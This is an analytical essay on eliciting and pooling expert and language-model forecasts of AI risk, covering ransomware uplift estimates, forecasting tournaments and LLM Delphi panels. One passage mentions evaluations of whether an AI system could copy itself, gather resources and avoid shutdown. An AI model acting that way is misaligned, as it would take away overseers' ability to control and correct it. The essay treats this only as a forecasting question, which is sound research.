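A much smaller study does publish every answer before and after discussion. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists about one step in an attack on a large company. The specialists estimated how likely criminals who had already got in with a targeted phishing email were to succeed in creating malware with an AI system's help. They received a baseline of 25% for criminals without such help, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

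Their evidence about the AI system came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The difficulty of each exercise is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the specialists to assume, for each one, that it was the hardest the AI system could solve. The specialists had seven and a half minutes per exercise to read and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

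To keep the discussions manageable, the researchers divided the specialists into two groups, with colleagues from the same organization in different groups. Nine people took part. Two left after an hour, and the researchers dropped the answers of two others who had misread the question. This left seven people for the first two exercises and five for the rest. The table shows the average answer in each group:

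| Fastest human solution | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Gap after discussion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% → 28.3% | 41.8% → 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% → 41.5% | 27.4% → 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 33.7 |

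After discussion, the groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, though there was little disagreement within each group. On the hardest exercise, group A's final answers were 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining members of group B answered 38%. A client who had hired only one of these groups would have seen what looked like a firm consensus.

Murray and colleagues trace the gap to the argument that prevailed in each group, and both arguments are reasonable. Members of group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI system that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Members of group B argued, in effect, that real attacks are messier than exercises and that using an AI system well is itself a rare skill.

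The individual answers suggest that the groups moved apart early. On the last four exercises, the gap between them averaged 19.1 points before members discussed the exercise and 20.5 points afterward, so no single discussion created it. If talking drove the groups apart, it did so mostly by giving members a way of thinking that they took into the next exercise. One member of group B described this effect, writing that the discussion had led them to ask whether an exercise resembled a real network as well as whether it was hard.

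The groups may also have differed from the start. Before any discussion, members of group A gave slightly higher answers to the first exercise than members of group B, except for one person in group B who answered 75%. On the second exercise, everyone in group A started with a higher answer than everyone in group B. If seven people with fixed opinions were randomly divided into groups of four and three, everyone in one group would answer higher than everyone in the other about 6% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation, and the later exercises add little evidence because the same people answered them.

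The researchers noticed that people were making different assumptions, so some of the gap may not reflect disagreement about AI. The specialists asked how good the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the AI system could solve the exercise every time or only once. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answer each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

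The 75% estimate shows that discussion can be useful. The member who gave it dropped to 30% after five minutes of discussion and began the next, harder exercise at 25.1%. Such a large change looks more like correcting a misunderstanding than giving in to pressure, although the published answers include no explanation.

A better design could separate these causes. If everyone answered all five exercises before any discussion, the first answers would show how much the groups differed at the start. If the groups then exchanged written arguments and answered again, any remaining gap would be harder to attribute to one side not having heard the other. The pilot ended with only five people, so it can't establish how large such gaps usually are, but it does show that when several specialists agree after talking, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

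### From estimates to a risk model

The pilot covered one step of an attack. The larger ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, published in December 2025, needed estimates for a complete one. In its scenario, a moderately capable criminal group breaks into a smaller company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The model calculates the expected damage in a year as

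number of attacker groups × attacks per group × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The attackers must complete every stage to succeed, so the model also calculates the probability of success as a product, multiplying the probability of completing each stage given that they completed the one before.

Historical data and expert review supplied values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The panel then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test exercise. Murray and colleagues describe this use of experts in their general method as an intermediate step. They would prefer to calculate risk directly from measured capabilities, but nobody knows how to do that.

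The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and each benchmark had five exercises, so a full set was 50 estimates per person, each with a best guess, limits, a confidence level and reasons. To reduce the work, the researchers left out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI. Experienced forecasters led an online discussion. The specialists did the rest in their own time, which gave them far longer than the 15 minutes per exercise in the pilot. The study describes only one workshop, so its results can't be compared with a second group's to check whether the discussion had settled on one of several reasonable arguments.

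The answers enter the model through a simulation, which fits a curve to each specialist's best guess and limits for each factor. Each run picks one specialist at random, draws a value from each of that person's curves, multiplies the values as the model specifies, and records the damage. The results of many runs form a distribution. This procedure amounts to an equal-weight linear pool of nine complete risk models.

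Because the simulation picks one person at a time, it preserves the pattern that someone who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the others. This can change the result considerably. Suppose one specialist gives each of three stages an 80% chance of success and another gives each 20%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 51.2% and 0.8%, which average 26%. Averaging the estimates for each stage first would give 50% three times and a final probability of only 12.5%.

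It also makes the mean very sensitive to the most pessimistic person. A specialist whose figures are twice everyone else's on all four main factors predicts 16 times as much damage. If the other eight agree with one another, that specialist accounts for two thirds of the panel's mean despite having a ninth of the weight. Similarly, in the published results, the mean of the human panel's damage distribution lies above the distribution's middle half, so a minority of very high values determines the mean.

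Disagreements between groups grow in the same way. In the pilot, group A's final answer on the hardest exercise was 1.9 times group B's. If two groups differed by that factor on each of three stages of an attack, their estimates of the total damage would differ by a factor of almost seven.

The specialists agreed more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. This may be only because quantities have no upper limit, but disagreement about them also grew as the test exercises got harder. Some answers look like mistakes. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every exercise, regardless of difficulty.

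The researchers also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the panel's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between specialists. The researchers regard a high correlation as a sign that a specialist takes disagreement seriously. That interpretation is sensible if everyone has the same information, but a specialist who has investigated real ransomware cases may have good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate.

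### Objections from risk modellers, and some replies

Jackson and colleagues report a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether such models can support decisions at all. Several of the experts' objections apply directly to the ransomware study. Three people co-wrote both the study and the workshop report, so the criticism comes partly from people who are building these models and want them to succeed.

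Participants complained that asking experts is slow, expensive and vulnerable to bias, and that few people understand both a field such as cybercrime and current AI systems. Only nine of 43 invitations were accepted, which supports these complaints. One response is that more specialists will gain experience with AI, which would ease the shortage but not the cost. Practised forecasters could fill some places on a panel, though participants doubted that forecasters could judge highly technical steps. Language models are a third option, and both the pilot and the ransomware study have versions that use them.

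Another objection was that detail creates false precision. When the inputs to a model with many stages are guesses, a small change in them can reverse its conclusions, even though the model looks more rigorous than a single guess. Participants suggested simpler models, results stated to the nearest factor of ten, and tests of how much the output changes when an input does. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different structures. Two models may give different totals for the damage but still rank safeguards in the same order by how much they prevent. That ranking may be enough for a company choosing between safeguards, but a regulator with a fixed limit needs the total. Models that use the same experts can also share the same errors.

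Most models also assume that their factors vary independently, which is rarely realistic. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling these links takes many more estimates, because ten factors form 45 pairs, but ignoring them can greatly understate the expected damage. Suppose each of the four main factors is equally likely to stay the same or to triple. The expected damage is 16 times the baseline if they vary independently, but 41 times if they all triple together or not at all.

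The ransomware study partly addresses this problem. All its factors depend on how well the AI system does in tests, so a more capable system raises several of them at once, and drawing one specialist's answers at a time preserves that specialist's general optimism or pessimism. But if a specialist is unsure whether AI will change cybercrime a little or transform it, that uncertainty affects every factor, and the model has no direct links between the factors to represent it.

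Models of a few scenarios also leave out everything else that could go wrong, so participants thought that many current models give only a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. The MIT and Queensland panel was broader, covering 24 kinds of risk, but its members didn't have to describe the steps by which any of those risks would lead to catastrophe, which makes their figures harder to check.

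Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, while most risk models describe a single moment. Because the ransomware model links damage to test results, analysts can look up a new estimate when a better AI system appears, without reconvening the panel. This method works only until AI systems solve every exercise in the test, and it assumes that companies' defences haven't changed. Workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep such models up to date.

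The hardest objection to answer was that nobody can compare these models with the catastrophes they describe. Participants proposed checking parts of a model separately, and testing whether its ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can expose a faulty model, but a model that passes may still be wrong, particularly if the experts know each other's arguments. This is a practical concern because the field is small. Malcolm Murray led the pilot and the ransomware study, co-wrote the workshop report, and co-wrote the MIT and Queensland study, whose panel included many of its own authors. An analyst should therefore check how many people, reports and test results two of these studies share before treating their agreement as confirmation.

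## When experts argue and do not converge

In DeGroot's model of repeated averaging, a panel eventually agrees if at least one member's opinion reaches everyone. In 2022 and 2023, researchers paid people who disagreed about AI catastrophe to argue for weeks or months, and the participants ended almost as far apart as they began. Two changes to the model allow for lasting disagreement.

### Opinions tied to a starting point

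The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen assumed that people keep returning to their initial opinion while they listen to others. In their model, each evaluator's new estimate is

*xᵢ*(new) = *gᵢ* × *xᵢ*(start) + (1 − *gᵢ*) × (*wᵢ₁x₁* + *wᵢ₂x₂* + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*)

The tie *gᵢ* is the weight that evaluator *i* always gives to their initial opinion. If everyone's tie is 0, this is DeGroot's model, and if everyone's tie is 1, nobody changes their opinion.

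Take the hub network from earlier, where E starts at 60% and everyone else puts half their trust in E. With a tie of one half, A's first revision takes A from 2% to 16.5%, not to 31%. The estimates stop changing when another round would leave them where they are. For A, B, C and D, that happens when

*x* = (2/3) × (initial opinion) + (1/3) × (E's final opinion)

Solving this together with E's own equation gives the third row of the table:

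| Tie | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 39.8% | 40.7% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 19.4% |

A tie of 0.1 is enough to keep A and E eight points apart, however long they talk. But the ties also limit the hub's influence on the average. With ties of one half, E's initial opinion has 41% of the weight in the panel's mean, compared with 71% in the full consensus. The mean then has the random error of 3.9 equally weighted evaluators instead of 1.9, so a panel can produce a better average when its members don't fully agree.

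Ties can do harm when only some members have them. Suppose that A and E never move, while B, C and D have no tie and trust all five members equally. B, C and D all end up at 31%, halfway between A and E. Their initial opinions of 5%, 10% and 20% have no effect, so A and E alone determine the result even though most of the panel is open-minded.

### Listening only to people nearby

In bounded-confidence models, people give no weight to opinions that are too far from their own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a version in which each person averages all the opinions within a fixed tolerance and ignores the rest. For A to E, the result depends on the tolerance:

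| Tolerance (points) | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5.6% (A, B, C), 20% (D), 60% (E) |
| 12 | 8.9% (A, B, C, D), 60% (E) |
| 39 | 9.3% (A, B, C, D), 60% (E) |
| 41 | 17.4% (everyone) |

With a tolerance of 12 points, D's estimate is at first too far from A's for A to consider it. C's estimate is close enough to D's, and stays high enough, for D to move down toward the others. After one round, A, B, C and D are all close enough to consider one another's estimates, but E never considers anyone else's. With a tolerance of 41 points, D can consider E's estimate, and that one connection makes the whole panel converge. Without D, the panel would split even at that tolerance.

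When bounded confidence splits experts into camps, everyone inside a camp agrees exactly, whereas ties leave opinions spread out. Each camp may take its internal agreement as support for its view.

An experiment by Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, partly supports the idea. They asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions, showed them another participant's answer and level of confidence, and let them revise. People kept their own answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% and adopted the other answer 4%. Participants moved most when the other answer was moderately far from their own. When it was close, they tended to keep their answer and become more confident. When it was very far, they moved less, though most still compromised with someone much more confident.

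So distance between opinions weakens influence but doesn't eliminate it. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated repeated meetings among 52 people who behaved this way, most moved toward a similar opinion, but some separate clusters of opinion remained. The questions were trivia, such as the melting point of aluminium, and participants had no professional stake in the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

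The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to get participants to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants could win prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and the organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030.

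These are the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
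| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk is larger for later dates in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

Debate did little to close the gap between the two sides. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

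The format may partly explain why the two groups did not converge. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others suspected that team loyalties made people stubborn. Figures that readers quoted from the full report also suggest that the groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

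Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

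*The Extinction Tournament*, a widely read Astral Codex Ten commentary on the results, suggested another explanation: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough time to absorb them. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

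Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to give a chance above 10% of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The researchers found these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and a wider search among AI safety and generalist researchers.

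The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with a member of the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. The estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 moved as follows:

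| Camp | Median | Mean | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% → 0.12% | 0.54% → 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% → 20% | 28.4% → 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI developments. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. Much of the small convergence therefore came from events outside the debate.

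A comparison with DeGroot's model shows how little the camps influenced each other. If each had given the other's median just 1% of the weight once a week, averaging in percentage points would have moved the sceptics from 0.1% to about 2%. Averaging log odds would have moved the sceptics to 0.15% and the concerned camp to 18%, but the actual medians moved even less than that.

### Looking for questions that would settle it

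In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. They turned the best 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and examined four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then believe about existential catastrophe.

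One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned camp, because years of progress would have passed without such abilities appearing. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Halving the gap would take about 13 such questions, even if each closed the same share of whatever gap remained. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once.

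There is a mathematical reason why a sceptic can't expect to change much. If she thinks the crux has probability *c*, her current estimate *p* must satisfy

*p* = *c* × *p*(if yes) + (1 − *c*) × *p*(if no)

Since the last term can't be negative, *c* can be at most *p*/*p*(if yes). Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to news that would raise it to 20%. If she thought such news was more likely than that, her estimate should already be higher. The failure to find a decisive question therefore follows partly from the size of the disagreement, though this doesn't make her estimate right.

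The camps also differed on which questions were most informative. For the concerned camp, these were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for the sceptics they were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Research that resolved one camp's doubts would therefore often not change the other's views.

### Why the gap stayed open

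The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the camps had failed to engage with each other's arguments. In a final survey, each camp could summarize the other's best arguments much as the other camp would have, although some people still complained of being misunderstood.

One pair of summaries shows how people can reason in the same way and reach very different estimates. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that avoiding it would require many things to go right. Suppose that each story has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance. Someone who thinks extinction requires all five steps would put its probability at 7.8%, while someone who thinks survival requires all five would put the probability of extinction at 92%.

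The two camps started from different defaults. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this difference came from the position itself rather than the people holding it, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain how it would happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests that the case is weak. That reply would be stronger if the records covered similar questions, but most evidence about skilled forecasters comes from questions that resolve within two years.

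Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The concerned camp's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The probabilities were similar for a broader set of terrible outcomes within a thousand years, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population. The concerned camp gave these 40% and the sceptics 30%.

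Rational people could have gone on disagreeing like this if they started with different prior probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. If Bayesian agents have the same priors, and their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those current probabilities must be equal. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic. Without it, even complete agreement about the evidence doesn't bring people together. If two people agree that a test result multiplies the odds by ten, someone at 0.1% moves to 1% and someone at 25% moves to 77%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 333, and the gap in percentage points has tripled.

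Karger and colleagues, in their article on the tournament, think the result makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. They report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. But different priors would also matter most in the long run, so the extreme forecasts fit both explanations. Lack of feedback affects sceptics too. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores by predicting one another better, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members talk a lot.

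The adversarial collaboration gave another hint of social influence. In both camps, one of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in those peers' judgment than a wish to conform. In influence-network terms, participants gave weight to people in their own camp and very little to people outside it.

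AI risk may be an unusually hard subject for adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars can often run an experiment together, but no one can run an experiment now to find out what will happen by 2100.

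Later results haven't favoured either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, but the Institute leaves open how much a good record on them should count in judging forecasts for 2100.

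### What pooling does to two camps

Suppose that half of a panel of 22 puts the risk at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 20%. The linear pool is 10.05%. The odds pool is the geometric mean of odds of 0.001 and 0.25, which gives 1.6%. The median is 10.05% by convention, because with an even number of answers it is halfway between the middle two. Replacing a single member changes the results as follows:

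| Panel | Linear pool | Median | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at 0.1%, 10 at 20% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 11 at 0.1%, 11 at 20% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 at 0.1%, 12 at 20% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |

The median is the least stable rule here, although it usually resists outliers best. It doesn't reflect the smaller camp's estimates, so replacing one member of the evenly split panel with someone from the other camp moves the estimate from 10.05% to either 0.1% or 20%.

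The odds pool still reacts strongly to very low answers. If the low camp said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%. People find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart. According to a reader of the report, asking for odds instead of percentages in a public survey that accompanied the tournament lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be smaller among practised forecasters.

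The right pool depends on why the experts form two clusters. If everyone is estimating the same thing and errs at random in log odds, the truth probably lies between the clusters, and the odds pool is a sensible estimate of it. But two tight clusters are poor evidence of random error and look more like two rival theories of how AI will develop. If they do reflect rival theories, and the theories are equally likely, the linear pool is right, as it is for evaluators who assume different scenarios, and the odds pool is too low by a factor of six.

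Weighting the camps equally is a choice, and a simple pool leaves the weights to whoever recruited the panel. Suppose all 88 superforecasters in the tournament had answered 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and all 29 AI experts had answered 3%. The linear pool would be 1.0%. If the group sizes were reversed, it would be 2.4%, although neither group had learned anything.

### Reporting the camps separately

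In the example, nobody on the panel believes 10%. A reader who sees only that figure may assume that most of the experts put the risk at about one in ten, and may expect more discussion to sharpen the estimate. Reporting two figures would show that the experts disagree about which theory is right. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the tournament's purpose was to set out what experts think and what accurate forecasters think, while admitting that both might be wrong.

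People also repeat single figures without saying whose estimates they are. The introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That figure is the AI experts' median, while the median among superforecasters, who outnumbered the experts three to one on that question, was 0.38%.

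An expected share can also be mistaken for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a standing panel of AI experts that the Institute set up later. The Institute had asked members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. After readers objected that the report presented this as a probability, the Institute changed the wording. An expected share and a probability differ most when a panel is split into camps. If everyone is certain that 23% of the members will choose "rapid", the chance that a majority will do so is zero.

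*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally against giving a single probability. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which the paper calls "belief", and could be as high as 4/6, which it calls "plausibility". On this view, most uncertainty about AI risk is like not knowing which sides have stars, rather than not knowing how the die will land, and an honest report would give both numbers. The medians of a panel's camps are not limits of this kind, however. In the adversarial collaboration, individuals' final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 55%.

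Reporting the camps separately can make them look more distinct than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement and left out people in the middle. Even so, the highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned camp was 2.4%. Those two people were much closer to each other than to the medians of their own camps. Publishing all the individual answers avoids this problem.

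### A decision still needs one number

A regulator has to decide whether to allow an AI system's release even when the panel is split, and any decision implies something about the risk, even if the regulator never chooses a figure. A safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 billion loss is worth up to $2 billion if that risk is 20%, and up to $10 million if it is 0.1%. If one government office adopts the concerned experts' 20% and another adopts the sceptics' 0.1%, the first could spend $1.9 billion on a safeguard while the second refuses to spend $11 million on an equally effective one. Using one figure for both decisions would prevent that.

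The figure doesn't have to come from counting heads. If *w* is the regulator's probability that the concerned camp is right, the risk is

*w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.1%

and she can calculate how large *w* must be before the risk exceeds her limit:

| Limit | The risk exceeds it if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 15% | 75% |

With a limit of 1%, she would need to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics were right to approve the system. She doesn't need a precise value for *w*, and a panel with 15 sceptics and 7 concerned members should lead to the same decision as one with 11 of each. With a limit of 15%, she would need strong grounds for preferring the concerned camp to stop the system, and the experts' track records don't provide such grounds. This calculation uses both camps' figures, gives a definite answer, and makes the regulator responsible for a judgment that a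 pooled estimate would hide.

Sometimes the choice of *w* makes no difference. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. In the tournament's surveys, superforecasters and experts divided money and researchers among several global risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of any additional resources, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these risks.

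## Panels made of language models

Language models can complete a Delphi study far faster and more cheaply than human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave panels of language models the questions from the human ransomware study. A panel built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished in about eleven minutes and cost $11. One built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 took the same time and cost $76. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

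At those prices, an analyst can also repeat a study with a reworded question or a new report in the briefing, and the panel's members won't be anchored to their earlier answers. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the briefing for a study of melting ice sheets, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that the panel responds to evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount.

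The main difficulty is that copies of one model aren't independent. Human specialists have had different careers, but the copies share the same training even when an analyst gives them different job titles. If that training makes the model overrate attackers, adding more copies won't correct the error.

### How the model panel works

Lorenz and Fritz create the panel by giving one model five personas, each a written description of the expert it should answer as. For the cybersecurity questions, the personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

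The personas then go through a two-round Delphi study, in which the model also acts as mediator and writes the anonymous summary between rounds. The analyst usually takes the mean of the final answers, or the median when a few of them may be very high. For questions that ask for percentiles, she uses a linear pool with equal weights.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions of all the agents.

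| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, average error | Opus 4.1: correlation, average error | Average error when guessing the mean of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 points | 0.95, 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 points | 0.98, 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 points | 0.93, 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

Memorized results probably don't explain this accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any context, GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

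The panels' accuracy came largely from the models' prior information about which AI systems are stronger. Without agent and benchmark names, the correlation on Cybench was −0.22. Guesses near the average of the other agents' scores tend to produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a high scorer lowers that average. On BountyBench, part of the correlation also arose because repairing a known flaw is much easier for these agents than finding one. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

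These tests give limited support to estimates of real-world harm. The panel mostly had to place one agent's benchmark score among the known scores of many others. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel knew about, and a risk panel usually has to extrapolate beyond known cases in this way. The personas also answered only once, so the tests don't measure whether the mediator and the second round improve accuracy. The personas' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

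### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware pilot in which two groups of human specialists had ended up 16.6 percentage points apart. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5.0 points on average. Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points, mostly because Opus 4.1's estimates were higher. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to group A than human group B was, and at least 11.6 points from group B on average. Since nobody knows which human group was right, a close match with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

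On the exercise that the fastest human team solved in 123 minutes, the human groups estimated 39% and 30%, while the models' estimates were between 51% and 61%. The human specialists had noted that this solution time overstated the exercise's difficulty, and both models may have given the time too much weight.

In the ransomware study, the models' medians for probabilities were close to the human ones, but their answers about quantities were not. For the most capable AI system, the panels gave these medians:

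| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacker groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

The risk model multiplies these quantities, so replacing GPT-5.1's two answers with Opus 4.1's would raise the expected damage about 19-fold. Both models' written reasons include the same limits on criminal growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, and don't explain why the figures differ so much.

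### What happens when personas converge

On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz compared the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changing the model:

| Average difference per question | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The personas' final answers from one model were half a point apart, but switching to the other model would have moved the estimate by 4.4 points, nearly nine times as far. Someone who saw only one model's answers would miss the larger difference between models. Each panel used a single model, so no persona saw the other model's answers. The gap therefore does not show that the models considered and rejected each other's arguments.

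Mediation can remove a correct answer, as one question about ransom payments shows. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and they pay an average of $550,000. The intended figure was the average among victims who pay, but the question's wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The human specialists all used the intended figure.

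In the first round, one Opus persona answered $575,000 for the least capable AI system, and the other four answered $170,000 to $180,000. The mediator noted in its summary that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. That persona then lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and pointed out that the others were probably using a different definition. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona on both models gave a first-round answer within 6% of $550,000.

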